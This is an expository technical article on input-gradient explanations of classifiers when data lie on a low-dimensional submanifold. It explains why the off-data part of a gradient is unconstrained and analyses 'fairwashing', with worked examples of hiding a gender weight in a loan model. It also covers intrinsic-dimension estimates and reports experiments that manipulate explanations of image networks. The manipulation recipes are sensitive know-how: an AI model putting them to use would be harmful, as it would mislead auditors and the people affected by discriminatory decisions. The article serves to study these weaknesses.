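# Gradient-Based Explanations for Classifiers Whose Data Lie on a Lower-Dimensional Submanifold

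## Input gradients and data that fill only part of the input space

To find out which pixels an image classifier's label depended on, people often differentiate the classifier's output with respect to its input. This gives one number per pixel, and a large number marks a pixel where a small change would shift the output a lot. The same calculation works for any list of numerical features. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that explains why it rejected a loan application, partly to show that the decision did not rest on an illegal feature such as gender.

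A derivative describes how the classifier behaves very close to an input, including at points that would never occur in real photographs or loan applications. How much this matters depends on the shape of the data.

A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in an input space with D = 1,024 dimensions. A classifier for K classes maps such a point x to K scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. By convention, explanation methods differentiate the logit rather than the probability. The probability flattens near 0 and 1, so its derivative is tiny for any confident prediction. Below, g(x) is the logit of the predicted class, and the input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of its D partial derivatives ∂g/∂xᵢ, one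 for each feature.

### The explanation methods

An explanation, or attribution, is a vector that assigns each input feature a relevance score for one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the many methods for computing these vectors. Five of them recur in the literature on data surfaces.

The simplest gradient-based explanation is the gradient itself, ∇g(x), sometimes with the signs removed. Its known weakness is saturation, where a feature strongly affects a prediction but has a derivative near zero because g is flat near x.

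**Input × gradient** multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ. For a linear logit with no constant term, these products add up to the logit, so each one is the true contribution of its feature. For other functions, the products generally don't add up to the logit.

**Integrated gradients** compares x with a second input x′, the baseline, often an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies each averaged derivative by the distance that the feature travelled:

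IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

These scores always add up to g(x) − g(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule, because the integrand summed over features is the rate at which g changes along the line, so its integral is the total change in g. Software approximates the integral with a sum over, typically, 20 to 300 steps. Completeness fixes the total but doesn't determine how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of g = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½, while the baseline (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither result is wrong, since they compare the prediction with different baselines.

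**SmoothGrad** adds Gaussian noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients, E[∇g(x + ε)]. This average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of g, whose value at x is the mean of g over the noisy inputs. Some implementations average the absolute values of the gradients instead, so the result is no longer the gradient of any blurred function.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, starts with the score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit shares its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, the version with the name ε-rule sets

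Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

where the small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. In a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a total input z, this turns out to be input × gradient under another name, provided that the units have no bias terms and ε is negligible. To see it, suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂g/∂aⱼ. That holds at the output, where the activation is the logit. A ReLU unit that is switched on has an activation equal to its total input, so aⱼ cancels the denominator and leaves aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂g/∂aⱼ. A unit that is switched off passes nothing back. Adding up over j gives aᵢ times the chain-rule expression for ∂g/∂aᵢ, so the same relation holds one layer down, and by repetition it holds at the pixels.

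Anders and colleagues start the relevance at 1, while others start it at the logit. This rescales the whole explanation but doesn't change the ranking of pixels if the logit is positive. They use the ε-rule only in their theory. Their experiments use a rule that keeps only positive weights, plus a special rule for the first layer that accounts for the limited range of pixel values. With that combination, the explanation no longer matches input × gradient.

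### Directions along the data and directions off it

A submanifold is a smooth surface S inside D-dimensional space that looks, close up, like flat space of some smaller dimension d. A circle of radius 1 in the plane is an example with D = 2 and d = 1. One number, the angle θ, is enough to locate a point on the circle, and a short enough piece of the circle looks like a straight line. When the data lie on such a surface, S is called the data manifold.

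At the point (cos θ, sin θ), the direction (−sin θ, cos θ) is tangent to the circle and the direction (cos θ, sin θ) is perpendicular to it. In general, the tangent space at a data point is the d-dimensional set of directions in which a small move stays on S to first order. The directions perpendicular to the tangent space are the normal directions, and they span the remaining D − d dimensions.

Anders and colleagues have an example with three features. Their bank records gender, income and tax paid, and tax is always 0.4 times income. Every applicant therefore lies in a plane inside the three-dimensional input space, and the single normal direction is (0, 0.4, −1). Moving that way would mean more income and less tax, which the tax rule forbids. (Gender takes only the values 1 and −1, so strictly the applicants fill parts of two lines in that plane. The plane is the simpler picture.)

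Any vector splits into one piece along the tangent space and one perpendicular to it. Let U be a matrix whose d columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space at x. The projector P = UUᵀ keeps the tangential piece of whatever it multiplies and deletes the rest, so

∇g = P∇g + (1 − P)∇g

with the tangential part first and the normal part second. Here 1 stands for the identity matrix.

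Suppose the bank's logit is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. Its gradient is (0.9, 0.1, 0), which splits into a tangential part (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) and a normal part (0, 0.014, −0.034). If the bank used tax in place of income, with the logit 0.9 × gender + 0.25 × tax, every applicant would get the same score, because tax is 0.4 × income and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The gradient would then be (0.9, 0, 0.25), which has the same tangential part and differs only in its normal part.

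This holds for curved surfaces and for any smooth g. Let a curve γ(t) run inside S and pass through x at t = 0 with velocity v. The chain rule gives

d/dt g(γ(t)) at t = 0 equals ∇g(x) · v

The left side involves only values of g on S. The velocities of such curves make up the whole tangent space, so the values of g on S determine the product of ∇g with every tangent vector, and therefore P∇g. These velocities have no normal component, so the equations do not constrain (1 − P)∇g.

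The circle shows that a function's values on S do not determine the normal component of its gradient. Let g(x) = x₁ and h(x) = x₁ + c(x₁² + x₂² − 1). The term in parentheses is zero on the circle, so g and h agree there for every c, and no measurement on the circle can distinguish them. At the point (0, 1), however, g has gradient (1, 0) and h has gradient (1, 2c). With c = 50, the normal component of h's gradient is 100 times the tangential one. A bank or a software vendor could exploit this to display an explanation of its choosing. A finite training set constrains the gradient even less, because it provides labels only at isolated points of S.

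The clean split between tangential and normal parts holds for the gradient but not for every explanation built from it. Input × gradient mixes the two parts because it multiplies feature by feature. For an applicant with features (1, 1, 0.4), it gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) for one of the bank's two logits and (0.9, 0, 0.1) for the other, and even the tangential parts of these explanations differ.

### How much of an explanation lies along the data

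Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure the balance between the two parts with a single number. For an explanation E at a data point, the fraction in tangent space is

‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

which is 1 if E runs entirely along the data and 0 if it runs entirely off them. (They get the tangent spaces from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the images.)

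Even a random vector has some of its length in the tangent space, so the fraction ‖Pv‖/‖v‖ needs a baseline. If the D components of v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, v favours no direction, and we can rotate the axes so that the first d span the tangent space without changing the distribution of v. Then ‖Pv‖² is the sum of the first d squared components, and ‖v‖² is the sum of all D. The components are identically distributed, so each contributes on average 1/D of ‖v‖², and the first d contribute d/D. The random baseline is the square root of this, √(d/D). The average of ‖Pv‖/‖v‖ is slightly lower, because the mean of a square root is less than the square root of the mean, but for d = 10 the gap is only 2 or 3 per cent.

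For one dataset, Bordt and colleagues generated 32 × 32 images of digits from ten numbers each, so d = 10 and D = 1,024. The baseline is √(10/1024), about 0.1, so an explanation with a fraction of 0.1 on these images is no better aligned with the data than noise. They also enlarged the images to 256 × 256 pixels, which keeps d at 10 but raises D to 65,536, which lowers the baseline to 0.012.

The fraction is a ratio of lengths, so its square gives the share of squared length. A fraction of 0.1 corresponds to 1 per cent of the squared length, and a fraction of 0.5 to 25 per cent. The two parts are equally long when the fraction is about 0.71, rather than 0.5.

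The same arithmetic applies to SmoothGrad, because its Gaussian noise is such a random vector. On the 32 × 32 digits, 99 per cent of the noise's squared length, on average, comes from components pointing off the data, so SmoothGrad averages gradients at places where the classifier had no training examples.

### What is known about the dimension of image data

Everything above assumes that d is much smaller than D. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data satisfy this assumption. Two informal observations support it for images: pixels drawn at random almost never form a recognisable picture, and small changes of brightness or contrast turn any real picture into similar ones. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate d for image datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*.

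Their method estimates the data's intrinsic dimension, d, from the distances between neighbouring points. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d. The ratios between the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours can therefore be used to estimate d without knowing the surface itself. They found 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 values each, they found 26 to 43. They also showed that raising the intrinsic dimension has a clear effect on how many examples a network needs to learn a task, while enlarging the images has little effect.

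These figures are probably too low, as Pope and colleagues' own checks suggest. They took a generative network that turns 128 random numbers into an image and let only some of the numbers vary. With 10 free numbers, the estimates for one class of images settled around 10, as they should. With all 128 free, the estimates reached only 20 to 32. The true dimension could in principle be below 128 in that case, but Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) removed that doubt in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. They generated artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and the nearest-neighbour method gave estimates of 34 to 40.

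Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Just off the data surface, the network's correction points back to the surface in a normal direction. They count the independent directions among many corrections around one image and subtract that number from D to get d. This gave 98 and 100 on the artificial images. On MNIST it gave between 66 (for the digit 1) and 152 (for the digit 9), the latter roughly ten times the nearest-neighbour figure. As a cross-check, they trained autoencoders with increasingly wide bottlenecks. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a width of about 13 and levelled off near 152.

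Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, got a similar average from a different diffusion-based estimator, about 130 for MNIST and 170 for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. But their numbers depended strongly on the architecture of the network, and with the type that works best on images their automatic procedure failed to produce sensible values at all. The spread for MNIST alone is wide:

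| Method | Source | Estimated d for MNIST | √(d/D) with D = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour likelihood | Pope and colleagues | 7–13 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Nearest-neighbour likelihood, adjusted for curvature and uneven density | Pope and colleagues | 25 | 0.18 |
| Local principal components | Stanczuk and colleagues | 38 | 0.22 |
| Diffusion model, count of normal directions | Stanczuk and colleagues | 66–152 | 0.29–0.44 |
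| Diffusion model, change of density with noise | Kamkari and colleagues | about 130 | 0.41 |
| Global principal components | Stanczuk and colleagues | 706 | 0.95 |

The last row deserves little weight because that method looks for a flat space that contains the data, and it assigned 98 dimensions to a curve, which has one. The other estimates still differ by a factor of about twenty. This matters because, as the last column shows, a fraction in tangent space of 0.3 on MNIST would be far above chance if d is 13 and below chance if d is 130.

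The reliability of intrinsic dimension estimates is still unsettled. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the bias of the nearest-neighbour estimators grows drastically with the true dimension. They also point out that ordinary network layers cannot raise the dimension of what passes through them, yet the estimates routinely rise over the early layers, so even comparing two estimates is unreliable inside a network. They describe the manifold hypothesis as still under debate. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) avoids the problem by experimenting on synthetic images of chosen dimension, citing the difficulty of direct estimation for natural images.

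I wouldn't rely on these estimates for a precise d, but they do support the claim that d is much smaller than D. Even d = 152 with D = 784 leaves four fifths of all directions normal to the submanifold, and for ImageNet a tenfold error in the estimate would still put d below one per cent of D.

Image data probably form several surfaces rather than a single smooth one. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, observe that any handwritten 2 can be morphed into any other 2 through a series of 2s, whereas morphing a 2 into an 8 produces shapes that are neither. A generative network that maps one connected cloud of random numbers continuously to images cannot reproduce disconnected pieces. So they trained a separate small generator for each class, using the same total computation as one large generator. On MNIST, this cut a standard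 error score for image quality, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the data at random instead of by class raised the score to 23.7. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the results worse, perhaps because each of its hundred classes has few images. Their dimension estimates also differed between classes on every dataset except SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, though the nearest-neighbour method they used is biased downward.

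The argument about gradients still holds in this case, because it concerns one data point and the piece of surface around it. But the random baseline, √(d/D), can change from one image to the next because d can vary.

The second qualification is that every camera sensor adds small independent errors to the pixels, and this noise pushes images off the surface in all D directions. Real data therefore fill a thin layer around S, and their measured dimension depends on the scale of measurement. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a doughnut-shaped surface, which looks two-dimensional up close and like a one-dimensional circle from far away. Their estimator ignores any direction in which the data vary by less than a noise level set by the user.

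A layer of any thickness has the full dimension D, so exact values of g throughout it would determine the whole gradient, but in practice the constraint is weak. Suppose that the logits of two classifiers agree to within δ everywhere in a layer that extends a distance σ to each side of S. The difference between the logits can change by at most 2δ across the layer's width of 2σ, so their average slopes in a normal direction can differ by as much as δ/σ. If δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.001, the average slopes can differ by as much as 10, and the slopes at a single point can differ by more.

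## How an explanation can change while every prediction stays the same

A classifier's values on the data don't determine the part of its gradient normal to the data submanifold, so whoever builds the classifier can choose that part. Anders and colleagues argue that for any classifier and almost any explanation its owner might want to show, there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all data and whose gradient is close to that explanation. They call it fairwashing when the owner uses such a classifier to hide discrimination.

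The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface S, that the dimension d of S is much smaller than D, and that nobody compares the two classifiers away from S. The loan example does not need d to be much smaller than D, since it has d = 2 and D = 3, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Hiding the weight on gender

The bank's logit is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is a fraction of the highest income. A man therefore scores 1.8 points more than a woman with the same income, while income can change the logit by at most 0.1. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), makes gender's larger effect easy to see.

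Because tax is always 0.4 × income, the bank can add any multiple of 0.4 × income − tax to the logit without changing anyone's score. With a multiple of 1,000, the weights on gender, income and tax become

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

A man with the highest income has the features (1, 1, 0.4). His old logit is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and his new one is 0.9 + 400.1 − 400 = 1. But gender's share of the gradient (the size of its entry divided by the summed sizes of all entries) falls from 90 per cent to 0.9/1401, or about 0.06 per cent, and its share of his input × gradient falls from 90 to 0.11 per cent.

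Anders and colleagues planned to show this on two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results, so they generated artificial applicants. Using artificial data makes little difference, because the gradient of a linear logit is the same for every applicant.

The trick has two limits that are not visible in the percentages. The weight on gender is still 0.9, because the only normal direction, (0, 0.4, −1), has a zero in the gender coordinate. The bank has reduced gender's share of the total only by making the other weights larger. The two financial weights must also have opposite signs, because adding a large multiple of the normal direction raises one and lowers the other. Taken literally, the new explanation is that income helps an applicant and tax hurts. A bar chart of absolute values would not show this oddity.

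To remove the weight on gender itself, the bank would need a feature that duplicates it, such as a form of address coded 1 for Mr and −1 for Ms. It could then put the weight of 0.9 on the form of address and none on gender.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts the next value of a series from two past values, x₁ and the more recent x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals δx₁, so the models βx₂ and βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) make the same forecasts on all the data. Their gradients, however, are (0, β) and (−γδ, β + γ). If γ = −β, the second model reduces to βδx₁, and all the relevance moves from x₂ to x₁.

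In the experiment on these two models, the gradient-based score of x₁ was 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. KernelSHAP, which uses no gradients, gave it scores of 0 and 0.20. KernelSHAP replaces some features with reference values and records how the output changes. Replacing x₁ while keeping x₂ usually breaks the relation x₂ = δx₁, so this method also evaluates the model at points off the submanifold.

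The same construction works for any flat S. Suppose that the features obey D − d independent linear relations. We can write them as nⱼ · x = bⱼ, where the vectors nⱼ are perpendicular to each other, have length 1 and span the normal directions. Each relation allows the owner to add λⱼ(nⱼ · x − bⱼ) to the logit w · x. If h is the target explanation, the choice λⱼ = nⱼ · (h − w) gives the new gradient the same component along nⱼ as the target. After all D − d additions, the gradient is

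Pw + (1 − P)h

with the tangential part of the original and the normal part of the target.

### The same construction on a curved surface

On a curved surface, the normal directions change from point to point, so no fixed set of additions works. Given a function f on S and a normal vector v(x) at every point x of S, we need a function F on the whole input space that equals f on S and whose gradient at each x in S is the tangential gradient of f plus v(x).

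Close to S, there is an explicit formula. Let π(x) be the point of S nearest to x, and set

F(x) = f(π(x)) + v(π(x)) · (x − π(x))

The first term copies each value of f outwards along the normal directions, so this term is constant in those directions. The second term adds a slope because it varies with x − π(x), the displacement of x from the surface. On S this displacement is zero, so F = f.

To find the gradient, we need to know how π changes when x moves. Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, prove that for a twice continuously differentiable surface, π is differentiable near S and its derivative at a point of S is exactly the projector P. Suppose, then, that x starts on S and takes a small step u:

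- The nearest point moves by Pu, so the first term changes by ∇f · Pu, where ∇f is the tangential gradient of f. This equals ∇f · u, because ∇f has no normal part.
- The displacement grows from zero to u − Pu, so the second term changes by v · (1 − P)u. This equals v · u, because v has no tangential part.
- The vector v also changes slightly, but it multiplies a displacement that is itself small, so the effect is of second order and drops out of the derivative.

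The total change in any direction u is (∇f + v) · u, so the gradient of F on S is ∇f + v.

For a point at angle θ and distance r > 0 from the centre of the unit circle, the nearest point on the circle is at the same angle. With f = x₁ and a normal vector of length c pointing outwards, the formula gives F = cos θ + c(r − 1). At the point (0, 1) its gradient is (1, c), and c can be any number. The formula does not define F at the centre, which has no single nearest point because every point of the circle is equally far from it.

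Anders and colleagues use a different construction, which gives a function on the entire input space. They cover S with overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates. The first d coordinates run along S, and the other D − d are zero on S. Within each patch, they define a local function by evaluating f at the first d coordinates, then adding each remaining coordinate multiplied by the desired slope in its direction. This is the formula above in other notation if the remaining coordinates measure perpendicular distance from S.

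A partition of unity then joins the local functions. It is a set of smooth, nonnegative weights, one for each patch and one for the region away from S, that add up to 1 at every point. Each weight is zero outside its own patch or region. F is the weighted sum of the local functions, with the local function for the region away from S set to zero.

On S, every local function equals f and the patch weights add up to 1, so F = f. By the product rule, ∇F is the sum of two terms. The first is the weighted average of the local functions' gradients, which is ∇f + v because each of those gradients is ∇f + v. The second is the sum of each local function times the gradient of its weight. Since every local function equals f on S, this term is f times the gradient of the total weight, which is zero because the total weight is constant. Therefore ∇F = ∇f + v on S.

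This argument requires S to be closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Otherwise, even an ordinary extension may not exist. For example, the function 1/t is smooth on a line segment that lacks its end point at t = 0, but no continuous function on the whole plane agrees with it on that segment.

A smooth function on S can be extended to the whole space, which is a textbook result. Anders and colleagues add control over the gradient, and they suspect that this addition is obvious to specialists in differential geometry who never had a use for it. Their main text also requires v to be conservative, that is, the gradient of some function, but the construction does not need this condition and the version in their appendix drops it.

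### Which explanations the theorem covers

Their Theorem 2 applies this extension to explanations. Let g be a classifier's logit with bounded partial derivatives, and let h be a target explanation that varies smoothly over S, as a fixed picture does. Then there is a second function g̃ that equals g everywhere on S and satisfies, at every point of S,

(1/D) Σᵢ (∂g̃/∂xᵢ − hᵢ)² ≤ d/D

The left side is the mean squared error between the new explanation and the target. Because g̃ = g on all of S, g̃ and g also have the same loss on training, validation and test data. A classifier with K classes has K logits, and its owner can extend each separately.

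The proof uses the normal part of h as v. The gradient of g̃ is then P∇g + (1 − P)h, which differs from h only in the d tangential directions. Anders and colleagues first rescale g and h so that no component of either exceeds 0.5 in size, which they regard as harmless because it leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. Each of the d differences is then at most 1 in size, so their squares sum to at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound.

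The theorem gives a smooth function that a network with a given architecture might not be able to match. Anders and colleagues therefore trained image classifiers to approximate such functions.

Input × gradient needs an extra step. A feature with the value zero gets zero relevance whatever the gradient is, so no choice of classifier can change its relevance. Shifting the data so that the relevant features are not zero solves this. For example, a black pixel has a negative value in images whose pixel values have been normalised to mean zero.

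If no feature is zero, the owner can still choose the explanation freely in D − d directions. These are the normal directions scaled feature by feature, so they usually differ from the normal directions themselves. The published proof doesn't show this difference because it uses one set of coordinates both for the features and for the directions along and off S, but the number of free directions is the same.

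The result for ε-LRP, layer-wise relevance propagation with the ε-rule, follows from the method's equivalence to input × gradient in ReLU networks. The extension theorem produces a smooth function, but ε-LRP is defined only for networks, and a ReLU network has kinks. The result therefore also assumes that some ReLU network can closely match both the values and the gradient of the extended function. If the network has no bias terms, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The relevances must then add up to the logit, which can leave the owner with one fewer free direction.

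The theorem controls the gradient only on S. It does not cover integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line that lies mostly off S, except in special cases such as a linear logit with an all-zero baseline, where the method equals input × gradient. It also does not cover SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at noisy copies of the input that lie mostly off S.

### What the error bound guarantees

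The error bound d/D can be so weak that it does not guarantee that the target is visible in the explanation at all. For MNIST, Anders and colleagues set d to 30 when they estimated tangent spaces, so the bound is 30/784, or about 0.038. Suppose 5 per cent of the target's pixels have the largest allowed value, 0.5, and the rest are zero. The target's mean square is then 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A blank explanation has exactly this error, about a third of what the bound allows.

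The bound also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing both g and h by 10 divides the mean squared error by 100 without changing which pixels matter. Any pair of bounded explanations can therefore meet any such bound if both are scaled down enough.

Another problem is that the proof requires the limit of 0.5 to hold for the target's components along tangent directions, which a limit of 0.5 on each pixel doesn't guarantee. Suppose that brightening a whole image moves it along S. The unit vector in that direction has the entry 1/28 at each of the 784 pixels, since 28² = 784. If the target is 0.5 at every pixel, its component along this vector is 0.5 × 28 = 14. If g doesn't respond to brightness, neither does any classifier that agrees with g on S, so the error is at least 14²/784 = 0.25, well above 0.038. To satisfy the proof's condition, the owner would have to shrink the target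 28-fold, until every pixel is below 0.02.

If a classifier agrees with g on S, its gradient at any point of S has the form P∇g + n, where P projects onto the tangent space and n is a normal vector. The classifier's owner can choose n but cannot change P∇g. How closely the whole gradient can resemble the target h depends on the fraction of h that lies in the tangent space, ρ = ‖Ph‖/‖h‖.

Cosine similarity is a suitable measure of resemblance. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and unaffected by rescaling. If the owner sets n = c(1 − P)h and increases c, the fixed tangential part makes up a smaller share of the explanation, and the explanation turns towards (1 − P)h. The cosine similarity between (1 − P)h and the target h is √(1 − ρ²), so the owner can bring the explanation's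 similarity to the target as close to this value as they like.

The owner can do better if the angle φ between P∇g and Ph is less than 90 degrees. The best choice of c then gives √(1 − ρ² sin²φ), which reaches 1 when φ = 0. For a random target in 30 tangent dimensions, φ is usually near 90 degrees, so the gain is negligible.

For a random target, ρ is about √(d/D). The table compares the original bound with the sharper statement for several values of d. The values 13 and 152 come from the range of MNIST estimates in the previous section, and 43 is the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet.

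| Data | d | D | Bound d/D | Share of pixels at 0.5 up to which a blank map meets the bound | Cosine similarity within reach for a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 784 | 0.017 | 7% | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 30 | 784 | 0.038 | 15% | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 152 | 784 | 0.194 | 78% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 43 | 150,528 | 0.0003 | 0.1% | 0.9999 |

The conclusion of Anders and colleagues therefore holds for most targets, even though their bound is too weak to support it on small images. But "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the explanations. If the target looks like a natural variation of the image, such as a thicker handwritten stroke, ρ is large and the similarity √(1 − ρ²) is low. It is only 0.44 at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1.

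The owner regains some freedom when the display shows absolute values, because the signs of the entries no longer matter. Suppose the owner keeps the sizes hᵢ of the target's entries but picks their signs at random. The cross terms between pixels cancel on average, so the expected squared length of the tangential part is Σ hᵢ²Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the projector. These entries add up to d, so they average d/D. Unless the target is concentrated on pixels with unusually large Pᵢᵢ, some choice of signs reduces ρ to about its value for a random vector.

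The manipulated gradient doesn't have to be especially steep. Suppose the original gradient is no better aligned with the data than a random vector would be. With d = 30 and D = 784, its normal part is then five times as long as its tangential part. If the owner replaces this normal part with one of equal length that points towards a random target, the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the target is about 1 − d/D, or 0.96. A steeper gradient could raise this only to 0.98.

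### How noise in the data limits the freedom

The theorem assumes the data lie exactly on S, but noise spreads real data into a thin layer around S, where the two classifiers can disagree. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) studies the simplest case, a linear function fitted by least squares to N points near a flat S. Each point has independent noise of standard deviation σ in every normal direction, and the labels do not depend on the noise.

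Without noise (σ = 0), the normal weights don't affect the error, so every choice of them fits equally well. Adding noise (σ > 0) makes exactly one choice best. With high probability, and for large enough N, the length of that choice is at most C/(σ√N), where the constant C depends on the labels and the data distribution. The best normal weights are therefore small when N is much larger than 1/σ², which for σ = 0.01 means much more than 10,000 points. In their experiments with ReLU networks, He and colleagues needed many more points than in the linear case.

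Someone who wants to manipulate an explanation can settle for slightly less than the best fit. Adding a normal slope v to the logit changes the output for a noisy input by v · ε, where ε is the noise. Only the noise along v counts, so the typical change is σ‖v‖, however many normal directions there are. If a typical difference of τ between the two classifiers would go unnoticed, the owner can add a slope of up to

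‖v‖ ≈ τ/σ

In the loan example, suppose that the recorded tax differs from 0.4 × income by a typical error σ, measured as a share of the highest income. If the bank adds λ(0.4 × income − tax) to the logit, scores change by about λσ. Suppose that it tolerates changes of 0.1, which is as much as the whole range of incomes contributes to the original logit:

| Typical error in the recorded tax | Largest multiple λ | Resulting weights | Gender's share of the gradient |
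|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) | 0.06% |
| 0.001 | 100 | (0.9, 40.1, −100) | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 10 | (0.9, 4.1, −10) | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1 | (0.9, 0.5, −1) | 38% |

The multiple of 1,000 that Anders and colleagues chose is safe only if the records are nearly perfect, because an error of one thousandth of the highest income would move a score by a full point. A multiple of 10 still hides most of gender's influence, and an error would have to be a hundred times larger to move the score as much.

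For images, a rough comparison suggests that noise is a weak defence against this manipulation. The manipulated gradient at the end of the last subsection has a normal part as long as the original's. The two normal parts are nearly perpendicular, so their difference is about √2 times as long as either. To first order, the two classifiers' outputs on noisy inputs therefore differ by about 1.4 times the amount that noise already shifts the original's output. If the original is robust to ordinary sensor noise, the manipulation will barely affect its predictions.

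Noise also varies by direction, so a classifier's owner can make its output steepest in the directions where the data vary least. Real datasets even contain directions with no variation. He et al. demonstrate this with an MNIST classifier that is 98.14 per cent accurate. In the direction where the images vary least, the variance is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than in the direction where they vary most, which is effectively zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. (Corner pixels that are always black would produce this.) They then changed the network's first-layer weights along that direction. For an image of a 2, the output stayed the same however large the change was, unless they also shifted the image in that direction.

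The owner can get around the limit τ/σ because a function can be steep while staying close to zero. Let t be the distance from S in the direction of v. The owner can add τ sin(‖v‖t/τ) instead of the linear term ‖v‖t. The sine term has the same slope ‖v‖ at t = 0, but its magnitude never exceeds τ, however large ‖v‖ is.

On noisy inputs, the slope of this ripple varies between ‖v‖ and −‖v‖. With a sawtooth instead, nearly every noisy input has the chosen slope, because the function rises with slope ‖v‖ for almost all of each tooth and then drops almost vertically. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they can represent a sawtooth, though ordinary training may not find it. The average slope across the noisy layer still stays within the limit because the drops cancel the rises.

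To limit the slope at individual points, we need to restrict how quickly it can change. If the second derivative of the added function along t is at most κ in size, and the function stays within τ of zero for all t between −σ and σ, then a Taylor expansion at both ends gives

slope at t = 0 ≤ τ/σ + κσ/2

With τ = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and κ = 100, the bound on the slope is 10.5, just above τ/σ = 10. The slope can be arbitrarily large if κ is unbounded.

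Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. They start with a set of functions that the classifier might be. They call an explanation informative if the functions compatible with it form a less complex set than those compatible with the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

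By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function, because a function can have any gradient at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative once the function's gradients and curvature have low enough bounds. A gradient would therefore not be trustworthy just because the data fill all D dimensions. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth their classifier is, or supply explanations that hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

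## Experiments with manipulated image classifiers

Experiments with manipulated networks began a year before the theorem of Anders and colleagues.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took three networks that already classified ImageNet photographs well (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further with a second term in the loss. The first term still penalised wrong labels, and the second penalised the distance between the network's explanation and the kind of explanation they wanted. They did this for LRP and for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer. The LRP maps in these experiments also come from a late layer rather than from the pixels.

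The manipulations had four aims. Three were to make the map uninformative, and the fourth was to swap the elephant and fire engine maps in composite images that contain both. Each cell below gives the percentage of images on which the manipulation succeeded, followed in brackets by the change in the network's accuracy in percentage points. The swap rows refer to the elephant's map.

| Aim | Method in the loss | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
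|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move relevance to the image's border | Grad-CAM | 89.2 (−0.9) | 97.3 (−1.9) | 81.8 (−0.7) |
| | LRP | 87.5 (−0.6) | 83.2 (−3.1) | 26.6 (−1.9) |
| Suppress the most relevant pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 (−0.3) | 99.9 (−1.4) | 98.3 (−1.3) |
| | LRP | 96.3 (−0.8) | 61.5 (−2.4) | 53.8 (−2.1) |
| Shift the map's centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 (−1.8) | 67.3 (−1.4) | 72.7 (−2.0) |
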